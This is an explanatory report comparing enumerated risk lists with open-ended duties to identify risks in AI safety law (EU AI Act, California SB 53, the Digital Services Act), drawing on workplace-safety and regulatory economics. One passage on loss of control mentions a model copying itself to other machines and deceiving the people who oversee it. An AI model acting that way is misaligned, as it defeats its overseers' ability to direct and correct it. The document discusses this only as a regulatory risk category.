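# Listed risk domains and general duties to identify risks in AI law

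## Two ways for a law to say which risks must be assessed

AI safety laws such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 (SB 53) require developers of the most capable AI models to look for severe harms those models could cause, and to act on what they find. Both laws concern general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, which developers train on a very large body of data and customers use for thousands of purposes. This range of uses makes the law hard to write, because the developer can't make a short list of the ways its model could hurt someone, as the maker of a pressure cooker more or less can.

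A law of this kind has to define who it covers, how severe a harm must be to count, and what a developer must do about it. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, carries "systemic risk". The legal scholar Carey (2025) criticises this presumption in *Regulating Uncertainty*, because a smaller model inside critical infrastructure could be more dangerous. SB 53 mostly requires publication. A large developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a dangerous level. Other laws and bills also require the developer to reduce the risk.

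Legislators have two basic ways to specify which risks developers must assess. They can name the risks, or they can describe a kind of risk and require developers to identify risks that fit it. Most legislative texts combine the two.

### Lists, duties and mixtures

An enumerated list in a law names the risk domains a developer must assess. The list is closed if nothing outside it counts. SB 53's list is closed because a "catastrophic risk" must arise from a model "doing any of the following", a phrase followed by a short list of dangerous conduct. Once a developer has assessed every item on that list, it does not have to search for other risks.

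A list is open if the named items are only a minimum, as in the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs very large online platforms and search engines. Its Article 34, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, obliges platforms to assess "any systemic risks" from their services and lists four groups of risks that the assessment "shall include". On paper, a platform that covers all four but ignores an obvious fifth risk has broken the law.

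An open-ended duty requires developers to identify and assess all risks of a given kind or severity, without the law naming them all in advance. Article 55 of the AI Act, as set out in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", without listing those risks. The duty is still limited, because the Act defines systemic risk. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers only risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Digital Services Act uses the same term but, as Carey points out, never defines it. Every open-ended duty needs some such description of the risks it covers, and much of the disagreement over these duties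 is about whether the description is clear enough to follow.

A residual clause is a final item in a list that covers harms the list doesn't name. The best-known example in AI law is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which legislators passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed. The bill defined "critical harm" by three named harms and then added "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. An unnamed harm would have qualified if it was comparably severe, however it came about. In a comment thread under *Guide to SB 1047*, one reader objected that a court could easily stretch the phrase to cover things its drafters never had in mind. The named harms do provide a standard for comparison, since they include mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but people can argue for a long time over what is comparable.

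The severity threshold is the amount of harm a risk must be able to cause before the law applies to it. To meet SB 53's threshold, a risk must be capable of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of causing property losses above $1 billion. Under a closed list, a risk must both appear on the list and meet the threshold. A model that helps a thief steal $10 million may fit a listed item and still fall below the threshold. A hazard that could cause $10 billion in damage is also excluded if it would do so in a way that isn't listed.

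Lists of risks also differ in what they name. SB 53 lists things a model does, while the Digital Services Act mostly lists interests that can be harmed, such as fundamental rights, elections and public health. A hazard with an unfamiliar mechanism will often harm a familiar interest, so a list of interests can cover many more risks than a list of mechanisms of the same length.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models is the most important mixed form in practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, every signatory assesses four "specified systemic risks" and also searches for others.

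### The domains that lists usually name

Those four are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence roughly means large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.

CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials, including poisons such as nerve agents, organisms that cause disease, devices that scatter radioactive matter, and nuclear bombs. Few people can make any of these, partly because the work takes rare expertise. The worry is that an AI model could supply that expertise, step by step, to someone who lacks it. The code covers lowering the barriers for malicious actors, as well as accidents and help that makes an attack worse.

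Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists several possible causes, including a mismatch between the model's behaviour and its developers' intentions, the model's ability to copy itself to other machines, and deception of the people who oversee it. The term does not cover a model that does great damage while its operators can still stop it.

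Harmful manipulation is the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The code uses the term for strategic efforts, not for a single false answer from a chatbot. An example would be thousands of automated accounts that each hold a long, personal conversation with a voter who does not know they are talking to a machine.

These domains became standard through international discussion among governments and experts, which the EU's legislators treated as unfinished. *Recital 110*, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, says international approaches have "so far identified" weapons, cyberattacks and control as needing attention. It also mentions bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, and introduces its examples of systemic risk with "include, but are not limited to".

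### Who decides, and when

With a closed list, legislators decide which risks must be assessed before most of the models in question exist. Everyone else can only decide whether a given capability falls under an item on the list. If the list turns out to be incomplete, the legislature has to amend it, unless it has given a regulator the power to do so. The AI Act gives the European Commission that power over a different list, its annex of high-risk uses of AI, which the Commission must review every year. SB 53 also requires a yearly review, by the state's Department of Technology, but only of the definitions that determine which models and developers fall under the act, not of the definition of catastrophic risk.

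Under an open-ended duty, the developer surveys its own model before release, records the risks it finds and explains what it has done about them. The regulator then judges whether the survey was good enough. Article 55 allows a provider to rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written for use with EU law, has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. In practice, the drafters of these codes and standards decide much of what an open-ended duty requires. Carey objects that developers take part in the drafting, so the firms whose models create the risks help to define them.

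Courts usually get involved only after something has gone wrong. A residual clause relies on them most, because nobody can be sure that a harm is of "comparable severity" until a judge has ruled on one. But when a court decides also depends on when the law allows a suit. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care in advance, and an earlier version let the attorney general sue over negligent practices before any harm occurred. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* reports that a late amendment allowed such suits only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. After that change, a court would probably not have reviewed a developer's mistaken judgement about an unnamed risk any earlier.

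### What the two sides argue about

Defenders of lists usually begin with legal certainty, arguing that developers should be able to know in advance what the law requires and that a closed list makes this possible. Carey objects on similar grounds to the AI Act's concept of systemic risk, which he considers so loosely defined that it reproduces the uncertainty it was supposed to manage.

A duty to assess listed risks is also easier to enforce. A regulator can easily show that a developer skipped a named domain, but to fault a developer for overlooking an unnamed risk, it must prove that the developer should have seen it. Even with a list, someone must check compliance, and *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

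Anyone who wants to know which developer is more careful needs to be able to compare them, and California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that reporting should be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". Firms tend to sort risks in their own way when they have latitude. For example, Bernard (2024) found in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* that Meta had divided the Digital Services Act's risk groups into seven risks and added one of its own.

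Critics of open-ended duties object that they let a firm decide which risks to look for in a product it wants to sell, and Carey expects such firms to favour the risks they can measure. Supporters reply that developers know their models best, and that a list still leaves them discretion, since under SB 53 they set the thresholds at which a listed risk becomes serious.

Lists, however, can cause entrenchment, because they tend to preserve the concerns of the year they were written. Carey draws a parallel with EU fisheries law, where legislators regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish would survive, and scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large ones.

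The most serious objection to closed lists is that they create no duty to look for a hazard nobody listed, however much damage it could cause. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Danielsson (2026) makes a similar point about finance, warning that "a list of triggers is not a systemic-risk analysis" and directing attention to the underlying vulnerabilities.

### An invented market crash

A concrete case makes the blind-spot argument easier to judge. Suppose the following, and hold the facts fixed from one statute to the next.

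A developer with several billion dollars in yearly revenue trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. Over the next year thousands of investment firms, brokers and hobbyists use it to build trading agents, programs that read the news, decide what to buy or sell, and place the orders without asking anyone. They work independently and agree on no common strategy. One afternoon an ambiguous report about a large bank appears. The agents interpret it alike and sell. The fall in prices is itself a signal, which they also interpret alike, and within an hour there are hardly any buyers left. Share values drop by hundreds of billions of dollars. Several brokers fail, and their clients lose $3 billion in cash that the brokers were holding. (The cash matters because a California Assembly analysis of SB 53 mentions an exemption for risks that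 would result in a loss of the value of equity.)

Nobody dies or is injured, and nobody uses a weapon, hacks a system or tries to deceive the market. Each agent stays within the law and its owner's instructions, and its owner could have switched it off at any time. Investigators later trace the common reaction to the model, because agents with similar software but a different model did not sell together. The developer had tested its model for help with weapons and cyberattacks and for signs of resistance to control, but had never tested how thousands of copies would behave in one market.

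The developer could hardly claim that nobody had raised the idea. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that AI trading strategies could lead firms into correlated positions that amplify a shock. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, repeated the concern about autonomous agents in June 2026 and raised the possibility of "circuit breakers or kill switches". The agents also don't require a bank's resources. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes building an autonomous trading system on a laptop with an AI coding tool.

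Whether the agents would move together is less certain. The same commentary cites an April assessment by the Bank's Financial Policy Committee that finance had not yet adopted such systems in a way that posed systemic risk, though the committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly. The European Central Bank compared two kinds of AI in simulations. Agents that learned by trial and error coordinated closely and were prone to something like a bank run. Large language models, the kind in the invented case, were less prone to runs, and their behavior was more varied and less predictable. The uniform reaction is therefore the most speculative of the invented case's facts, and a developer asked to assess this hazard in advance could reasonably have disputed that it would happen.

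## Specific rules and general duties in safety law before AI, 1970 to 2021

Legislators had to choose between naming dangers and imposing a general duty long before anyone proposed to regulate AI models. Economists and lawyers usually discuss the choice as one between rules and standards. A rule settles in advance what the law requires, as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour does. A standard gives a general criterion, such as driving with reasonable care, and leaves a judge or regulator to work out afterwards what it required in the case at hand. (American workplace law, confusingly, uses "standard" for its detailed requirements, which are rules in the economists' sense.)

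An enumerated list resembles a rule and an open-ended duty resembles a standard, but the match is imperfect. SB 53 sets a rule for which domains a developer must assess, but it leaves the developer to decide how to test for them, so its requirement for how well to assess them is much closer to a standard. Any saving we expect from rules will therefore be smaller for a list like this than for a speed limit.

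### The cost of writing a law and the cost of applying it

The economic analysis of the choice between specific rules and general standards goes back to Ehrlich and Posner (1974), who argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* that the choice should depend on total cost. In *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, Fon and Parisi (2004) explain that rules are expensive to produce because lawmakers must do their research beforehand. Standards are cheap to produce but expensive to use, because legal advisers have to predict what they mean and adjudicators have to decide case by case.

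Let F be the cost of writing a law and c the cost of applying it once. After n applications a rule has cost F_rule + n × c_rule, and a standard has cost F_standard + n × c_standard. The two totals are equal at

n* = (F_rule − F_standard) / (c_standard − c_rule)

and beyond that number the rule is cheaper. Suppose that a detailed rule costs $12 million to write and $50,000 to apply, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $300,000 to apply. The rule costs $10 million more at the start and saves $250,000 each time, so n* is 40. At 20 applications the rule has cost $13 million and the standard $8 million. At 100 the figures are $17 million and $32 million. These numbers are invented, but the shape of the result does not depend on them.

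Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, refined the argument by separating whether a law gets its content before or after people act from how complex that content is, two questions that people often confuse. A rule can be simple, and a court can apply a standard in a complex way. A list of four risk domains is a simple rule. It takes little work to write compared with a technical rule on how to test a model for each domain, but it also saves less work later, because people still have to argue about the testing.

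The case for legal certainty fits into the same framework. Fon and Parisi argue that more people learn what the law requires when it is a rule, because lawyers can advise on it cheaply, and that people who know the law are more likely to adjust their conduct to it. Under a standard, inexperienced parties may have to guess what the law requires. This argument for rules is strong for a small builder who can't afford much legal advice and weaker for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. But even a very good lawyer can't tell such a company how long it must search for risks that nobody has named.

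Fon and Parisi then add what the simple formula leaves out, namely that laws go out of date. In their model lawmakers choose a level of specificity s to maximise

N × V(s, ω) − F(s, λ, κ) − N × C(s, σ, κ)

Here N is how often the law applies and V is its value each time, which falls as the rate of obsolescence ω rises. F is the cost of making the law, which rises with the difficulty of coordinating it with existing legislation (λ) and with the complexity of the regulated world (κ). C is the cost of each adjudication, which falls as the courts become more specialised (σ). Fon and Parisi assume that specificity loses more of its value the faster things change, so in their model lawmakers should write more specific laws when N rises and less specific ones when ω rises. If both rise, the best level of specificity may rise or fall.

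Their assumptions also imply that complexity favours general standards when cases are rare and detailed rules when they are common. Complexity makes a detailed law harder to write, but the law only has to be written once, whereas under a vague law complexity makes every case more expensive to decide.

### Few developers, many releases

By one estimate, only 5 to 15 AI providers face the EU's systemic-risk duties, whereas a workplace rule may apply to millions of employers. If ten developers each do one assessment a year, the detailed rule in the example above takes four years to break even. But a developer may release four important models or updates a year. If each release needs its own assessment, the law applies 40 times a year and the rule breaks even after one year.

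If the rule dates quickly and the legislature must rewrite it every two years at the original cost, then with ten assessments a year it never recovers that cost, because it is applied only 20 times before the next rewrite. With 40 assessments a year, it still recovers the cost. Whether the rule is worth writing therefore depends on how fast the technology moves, how many firms there are, and whether the law applies to each firm or to each release, which is a matter of drafting.

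With so few firms, a standard may also stay vague for years. Courts can turn a standard into something like a rule, because each decision clarifies what the law requires. Decisions about thousands of road accidents, for example, have made "reasonable care" much more specific. Ten developers who rarely go to court would produce very little case law.

Hazards that nobody has seen are harder to fit into the model. Legislators can't write a specific rule for them, however much they spend, because the information does not exist yet. A standard can in principle use information that arrives later. The simple cost comparison also omits the harm that each kind of law fails to prevent, which for severe risks can outweigh everything else. In the invented market crash described earlier, brokers' clients lost $3 billion in cash. A closed list that saves $250,000 on each assessment would lose that advantage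 if each open search had at least a 1 in 12,000 chance of finding and preventing such a loss.

That argument for open-ended duties is less decisive than it looks. Nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 12,000 or 1 in 12 million, and the losses are so large that the same arithmetic could justify almost any search. Searching also competes with other work. If developers neglect tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and so raise the chance of missing an equally large harm there by 1 in 12,000, the gain disappears. And the duty provides this benefit only if developers find the hazard beforehand. A court that decides after a catastrophe what the duty required is too late to prevent the harm, which is much less of a problem with car accidents.

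### The American general duty clause

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 combines specific rules with a general duty. It empowers the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to issue detailed rules. Its general duty clause also requires every employer to keep the workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA uses the clause mostly where it has no detailed rule, much as a residual clause covers risks that a list omits.

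An employer can contest a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal. Its decision in OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc* (2019) sets out what the government must prove:

1. Something about the workplace, or the work done there, was hazardous.
2. The employer recognised the danger, or others in its industry did.
3. The danger was likely to kill or badly injure someone, or was already doing so.
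4. Some workable precaution would have removed the danger or made it substantially smaller.

The government must also show that the employer knew of the violative conditions, or could have known of them with reasonable diligence.

Each of these elements narrows the duty. The recognition requirement matters most for unfamiliar risks, because it means an employer has no duty to discover a hazard that neither it nor its industry knows about. The first element requires a "significant risk". Courts have accepted a "meaningful possibility" of injury as enough, and the government need not show that an accident is likely, only that one would likely cause death or serious harm. But the evidence must be solid. In Kastalon, an earlier case about a carcinogen, the Commission rejected the government's quantitative risk assessment as too speculative.

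If a clause of this form applied to AI developers, and covered financial loss and people other than employees, a regulator could try to apply it to the market crash. The regulator could point to the Bank of England's warnings about correlated trading, but the developer would reply that banks had recognised the hazard and AI developers had not. The regulator would then have to show a significant risk, and the developer could cite the European Central Bank's simulations, in which language models were less prone to runs than other AI agents. Finally, the regulator would have to name a workable precaution, perhaps testing thousands of copies of the model in a simulated market, and show that it would have materially reduced the danger. Proving all this would be possible but difficult, because such a crash has never happened.

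### Heat on a roof in Ohio

The Sturgill case involved heat, one of the oldest hazards. On August 1, 2012, a crew of eleven was replacing the flat roof of a bank in Miamisburg, Ohio. One of them was a 60-year-old temporary worker on his first day with the company, which did not know that he had congestive heart failure. He started at 6:30 in the morning, when it was about 72°F, pushing old roofing material off the edge into a dumpster. The foreman had given him this task because it was the easiest. He collapsed shortly before noon, when it was about 82°F. His body temperature at the hospital was 105.4°F, and he died three weeks later of complications from heat stroke.

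OSHA cited the company under the general duty clause for exposing its employees to "excessive heat". An administrative law judge upheld the citation, but the Commission vacated it by two votes to one in February 2019, more than six years after the collapse.

The majority found that the government had failed to prove a hazard. Much of the argument concerned a National Weather Service chart, which assigns warning levels to combinations of heat and humidity for people with "prolonged exposure" or doing "strenuous activity". The crew had spent at most two of its five hours in the lowest warning range, and the government had offered no evidence of what the Weather Service meant by "prolonged". The witnesses had described the work as moderate at most. The judge had added 15°F for direct sun, although the chart gives an increase of "up to" 15°F, and the government's medical expert had settled on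 7.5°F without explaining why.

The government also lost its argument about precautions. It had proposed five, including gradual acclimatisation and scheduled rest, and its brief had presented at least four of them as alternatives. The majority therefore held that the government had to show that the company had not adequately implemented any of them. But the company already gave new workers lighter tasks and let them rest when they liked. The government argued that the company should have limited the man's time in the heat but, as OSHRC noted, never said by how much.

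Heather MacDougall, the Commission's chairman, joined the majority and wrote separately about fair notice, the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires before they are punished for breaking it. She argued that "excessive heat" was a "moving target". Heat is inherent in outdoor work, so employers can't remove it, and they can't tell from the phrase which temperature is too high or what to do about it. The Commission did not decide the case on this ground. The dissenting commissioner thought the government had proved every element.

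A lawyer quoted in Business Insurance's *OSHA use of general duty clause in citations troubles commissioners* argued that the decision does not rule out citations for heat illness under the clause. The government might have won with better evidence, but it has to gather such evidence afresh for each workplace, which is the high cost of application that the economic model predicts.

According to EHS Daily Advisor, the two commissioners in the majority also said that Congress had expected OSHA to write a specific rule once it had identified a hazard under the clause, but that OSHA kept relying on the clause instead. On this view, a general duty is a temporary measure that covers a new danger until the regulator knows enough to write a specific rule for it.

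For heat, the temporary measure has lasted half a century. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal research agency, recommended a heat rule in 1972. OSHA formally began work on one in October 2021 and published a proposal in August 2024. It held hearings in the summer of 2025 but had not issued a final rule by the end of that year. Heat is an extreme case, but the US Government Accountability Office found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a rule.

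The proposal shows what a specific rule would have added. It contains a figure, which the government could not give the Commission in 2019. It would require basic precautions from a heat index of 80°F, where the Weather Service's lowest warning range begins, so it would probably have applied on the roof for part of that morning. It would also limit a new worker to 20 percent of a normal shift in the heat on the first day, unless the employer took the stricter precautions meant for very hot weather.

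### Britain replaces detailed rules with a general duty

In 1970 the British government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. In its 1972 report, *Safety and Health at Work*, the committee counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations. It thought the system's most fundamental defect was that there was too much law. People had come to think of safety as a matter of detailed regulation by outsiders. Much of the law was also obsolete or hard to understand, and it dealt mostly with physical equipment and very little with how firms organised their work.

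Detailed rules had left some odd gaps. Factory law required employers to fence dangerous machinery, and in Close v Steel Company of Wales (1961) a worker sued after the bit of an electric drill shattered and a piece struck his eye. The House of Lords held that the fencing requirement was meant to keep workers from coming into contact with the machine, so it did not cover injuries from pieces that flew out, even though such injuries were familiar.

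The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 put a general duty at the centre of the system. Employers must ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and must protect other people whom their work puts at risk. The courts read "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

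Specific rules continued after Robens. The Act left the old ones in force until ministers replaced them, and ministers have since made detailed regulations on subjects such as asbestos and lead. The Act also provided for approved codes of practice. Breaking a code is not itself an offence, but an employer that did not follow the code and is prosecuted for breaking the law must show that it complied with the law in some other way. The EU's arrangement for AI is similar in this respect.

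The British duty is easier to enforce than the American clause, although its wording is broader. Section 40 of the Act requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In R v Chargot (2008) the House of Lords confirmed that prosecutors need only show that the employer exposed people to a material risk, and need not identify each thing it should have done. In the Sturgill case the government failed partly because it could not say what more the company should have done, which a British prosecutor would not have had to do. Whether general duties are unenforceable, as is commonly claimed, therefore depends heavily on who has to prove what, and legislators can decide that separately from the duty itself. The same issue arises for the duty of care debated in the US Senate in 2026.

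Trends in workplace deaths can't show whether the reform made work safer or which kind of law works better. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, reports that the number of employees killed at work each year fell by 73 percent between 1974 and 2007, but coal mining and heavy industry, which were among the most dangerous employers, shrank over the same period. American deaths also fell, from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023 by OSHA's figures, under a system that kept its detailed rules.

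The reform also had early critics. Robens believed that employers and workers naturally share more interests in safety than in most other matters, and so could largely be trusted to manage it together. The sociologists Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong replied in *Safety or Profit* (1973) that accidents often happen because managers press workers to keep production going. If they were right, a law that relies on firms to look for their own hazards gives the task to the people with the most reason not to find them. Carey later made a version of this argument against letting AI developers choose which risks to assess.

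### Laws that require firms to plan

A general duty requires a firm to be safe without specifying how to start, so legislators have often added a requirement to plan. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) and explained when to expect it to work.

Regulations differ in the stage of a firm's activity at which the government intervenes. Technology-based regulation prescribes what the firm does, for example by requiring a particular filter on a chimney. Performance-based regulation limits the result, such as the amount of smoke, and lets the firm choose the method. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, at the planning stage. The firm must study its own operations, identify what could go wrong, decide on precautions, check that they work and keep records that an inspector can read. American food law, for example, requires seafood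 processors to identify the points at which contamination could enter their products, set limits at those points and monitor them.

Coglianese and Lazer's conditions follow from what the regulator can know. If firms are much alike, the regulator can find one good method and prescribe it to all of them. If the regulator can easily measure the result, it can set a limit and let each firm find its own method. Management-based regulation makes most sense when firms differ too much to share one method and the result is too hard to measure. The law then makes each firm use information that it has and the regulator lacks.

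Information alone does not give a firm a reason to act. Where planning reveals ways to save money, a duty to plan may be enough, since the firm will want to make those savings. But if the firm's interests differ from the public's, it may write a polished plan and not carry it out. The regulator then has to require implementation too, and needs people who can tell a good plan from a poor one.

AI safety frameworks fit this description closely, so a closed list and an open-ended duty are largely two kinds of management-based regulation. Both rely on the developer's planning, but a closed list specifies in advance which risks the plan must cover.

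In American chemical safety law, an open-ended duty to identify hazards depends largely on a list. Since 1992 OSHA has required certain plants to analyse systematically everything that could go wrong in their processes, but a plant is generally covered only if it holds enough of a listed chemical or a large quantity of flammable material. Ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, was not on the list. In April 2013 a store of it at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (US Chemical Safety Board, 2016) drew attention to the omission. An older rule did govern how the company stored ammonium nitrate. But the chemical had been causing disasters for most of a century, so its absence from the list is hard to attribute to a lack of foresight.

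### Did planning reduce pollution?

*Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Lori Bennear, 2007) is the best-known statistical test of management-based regulation. Fourteen American states had passed laws requiring manufacturers to plan how to prevent pollution. In Massachusetts, for example, a plant that used large amounts of toxic chemicals had to study where it used them, look for ways to use less and have a qualified planner certify the plan. It did not have to carry out the plan.

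Bennear assembled annual records for just over 31,000 manufacturing plants from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report the chemicals they release. Only some states had planning laws, and they introduced them at different times, so she could compare changes in releases between plants that had to plan and plants that did not. Plants under planning laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by about 30 percent more than the others. They were also more likely to adopt measures that reduce pollution at its source.

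The effect lasted for about six years after a law came into force, but Bennear could not statistically distinguish it from zero after that. One plausible explanation is that the first plan covers the cheap improvements, leaving fewer for later plans. Another is that planning becomes routine paperwork, completed because it is due. The data don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters for policy because a regulator can do more about stale plans than about a shortage of cheap improvements.

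Thirty percent is a large effect for a law that mostly required paperwork, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. States chose whether to adopt these laws, and those that did may also have been pressing manufacturers in other ways. Plants reported their own releases, and the figures count pounds released regardless of toxicity. Still, every plant in the comparison had to report its releases publicly, whether or not its state required a plan, so the study estimates what planning adds to disclosure. That is close to the effect we would want to measure for a law that makes AI developers write and publish safety frameworks.

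### Differences between factories and AI developers

One of Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions, that outcomes are hard to measure, certainly holds for AI. A regulator can't reward a developer for a low rate of catastrophes when the expected number in any year is hopefully well below one. It is less clear that the other condition holds, that firms differ enough from one another. Leading developers build rather similar models by rather similar methods, and a regulator might reasonably require the same test for biological weapons from all of them. The developers differ more in how their customers use the models, and the trading agents in the invented crash came from such use. This suggests common requirements for the hazards that every advanced model shares, and open-ended planning for those that depend on a particular developer's products.

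Because there are so few developers, a competent office could study ten safety frameworks line by line and compare them, whereas no state could read 31,000 pollution plans with much care. But ten firms are too few for a statistical comparison like Bennear's.

AI developers and factories probably have different incentives, too. A factory that uses less solvent spends less on it, so a plan to reduce pollution can pay for itself. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a release or restrict a profitable product. It still has reasons to address the danger, including its reputation and the prospect of lawsuits. But the case for requiring developers to carry out their plans, not just write them, is stronger than it was for the plants in Massachusetts.

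Workplace law could also rely on evidence from frequent accidents. Inspectors investigate thousands of injuries and learn something from each one about which precautions fail. British workers can appoint safety representatives with a legal right to inspect the premises, and an employee standing next to an unguarded machine can see that it is unguarded. By contrast, most people whom a dangerous AI model could harm cannot see the developer's tests, so it falls to outside evaluators and the developer's own staff to notice when an assessment is poor.

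Finally, the pollution study tested something narrower than an open-ended duty. The planning laws left firms free to choose their methods, but the hazards were toxic chemicals that the government had already listed, and Bennear could measure an effect only because plants had to report on listed substances. Her results are good evidence that firms can find their own ways to reduce a danger the law has named, but she did not measure how well they find unlisted dangers, which an open-ended duty would require AI developers to do.

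## The EU's Digital Services Act: a general duty with named categories, 2022 to 2026

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest online services to look for "any systemic risks" every year, and the results have been public since late 2024. These results offer some evidence on whether firms find dangers that the law has not named. The Act combines named categories of risk with a general duty to look for others, an approach similar to the one the EU later chose for advanced AI models.

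### What Article 34 requires

The duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. They include Facebook, Google Search, Booking.com and Pornhub. Article 34 of the Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) requires each provider to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of its service in the EU. These risks can come from the service's design, how it functions, or how people use it. An online shop therefore can't ignore dangerous chargers just because independent sellers listed them.

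The assessment must include four groups of risk:

1. the spread of illegal content, which covers the sale of illegal products
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of children
3. negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

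The provider must then consider how its own systems affect these risks. The most important is often the recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees next, because it can show a harmful video or product to millions of people who never searched for it. Article 35 requires the provider to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. An independent auditor checks compliance, and the provider publishes the assessment and the audit.

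Providers must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. An image generator inside a social network, such as the one X offers through its chatbot Grok, could be such a feature.

As Carey noted, the Act never defines systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) summarise the resulting criticism in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. An open list gives regulators flexibility, but it also leaves the meaning of the term to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. It is also unclear whether the risk belongs to the whole platform, a single recommender system or the system that delivers advertisements. Hacker and colleagues still think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does, partly because it does not tie them to the most advanced services.

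Article 34 would probably not apply to the developer in the invented market crash, because selling access to a model does not make the developer a very large platform. If a platform of the required size had offered the trading agents, a regulator would have to rely mainly on the words "any systemic risks", since none of the four groups mentions financial stability. As written, those words are broad enough to cover the crash. The published assessments offer some evidence about whether they would have led the platform to look for the danger.

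### What the platforms looked for

The first 19 services finished their assessments by the end of summer 2023, according to *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments* (Broughton Micova and Enstone, 2024), but the public could not read them until more than a year later. Albert (2024) noted in *DSA risk assessment reports* that the release raised questions about redactions and formats. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), which covered all 19 services, called the reports an important step towards transparency because major platforms had never before assessed and reported on their risks in this way.

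Most other reviewers chose a smaller sample. Bernard read the reports for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025) covered those five and Google Search, concentrating on elections and public debate. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) has the most useful comparison of methods, based on two rounds of reports from social media platforms. Reviewers have studied shops and app stores less, although the only final decision on the assessment duty so far concerns a shop.

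Watolla found that very few services defined systemic risk, and that those that did stayed close to the Act's wording. X described itself as part of a "multi-platform risk environment" that bad actors misuse. Watolla objects that this shifts responsibility from the company to its worst users. It also affects how well a platform searches for risks, because a platform that attributes its risks to bad actors will look for bad actors and may pay less attention to its recommender system. Liberties and EPD, two civil society organisations, reviewed the second round against four benchmarks, one of which was whether each platform treated risks as structural or as misuse.

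The platforms added little to the Act's four groups. Bernard and Watolla both note that Meta has an extra category for behaviour meant to "deceive, mislead, or defraud users", though Watolla observes that it arguably falls within the existing groups. The other platforms only subdivided those groups. Several, for example, split illegal content into terrorist material, hate speech, child sexual abuse material and breaches of copyright.

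The four groups are so broad that almost any harm from a social network fits into one of them, so the platforms may have had little left to find. Or they may have stopped searching once they had something to write under each heading. We can't tell from the reports which explanation is right, so they don't establish that an open-ended duty adds nothing to a list. To decide between the explanations, we would need a serious risk outside all four groups that a diligent platform would have noticed. Hacker and colleagues argue that some systemic risks are missing from both EU laws, including those from interactions among many AI agents, which is roughly the hazard in the invented crash. But a social network could hardly have observed this problem on its own service in 2023.

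### Scales that do not match

Comparability is where the record looks worst for the Act. Platforms are supposed to consider how severe each risk is and how probable. Watolla found that they did so on different scales:

| Provider | Levels of severity | Levels of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Google | no scale | no scale |
| Snapchat | 3 | 3 |
| Pinterest | 4 | 4 |
| LinkedIn, TikTok and X | 5 | 4 |

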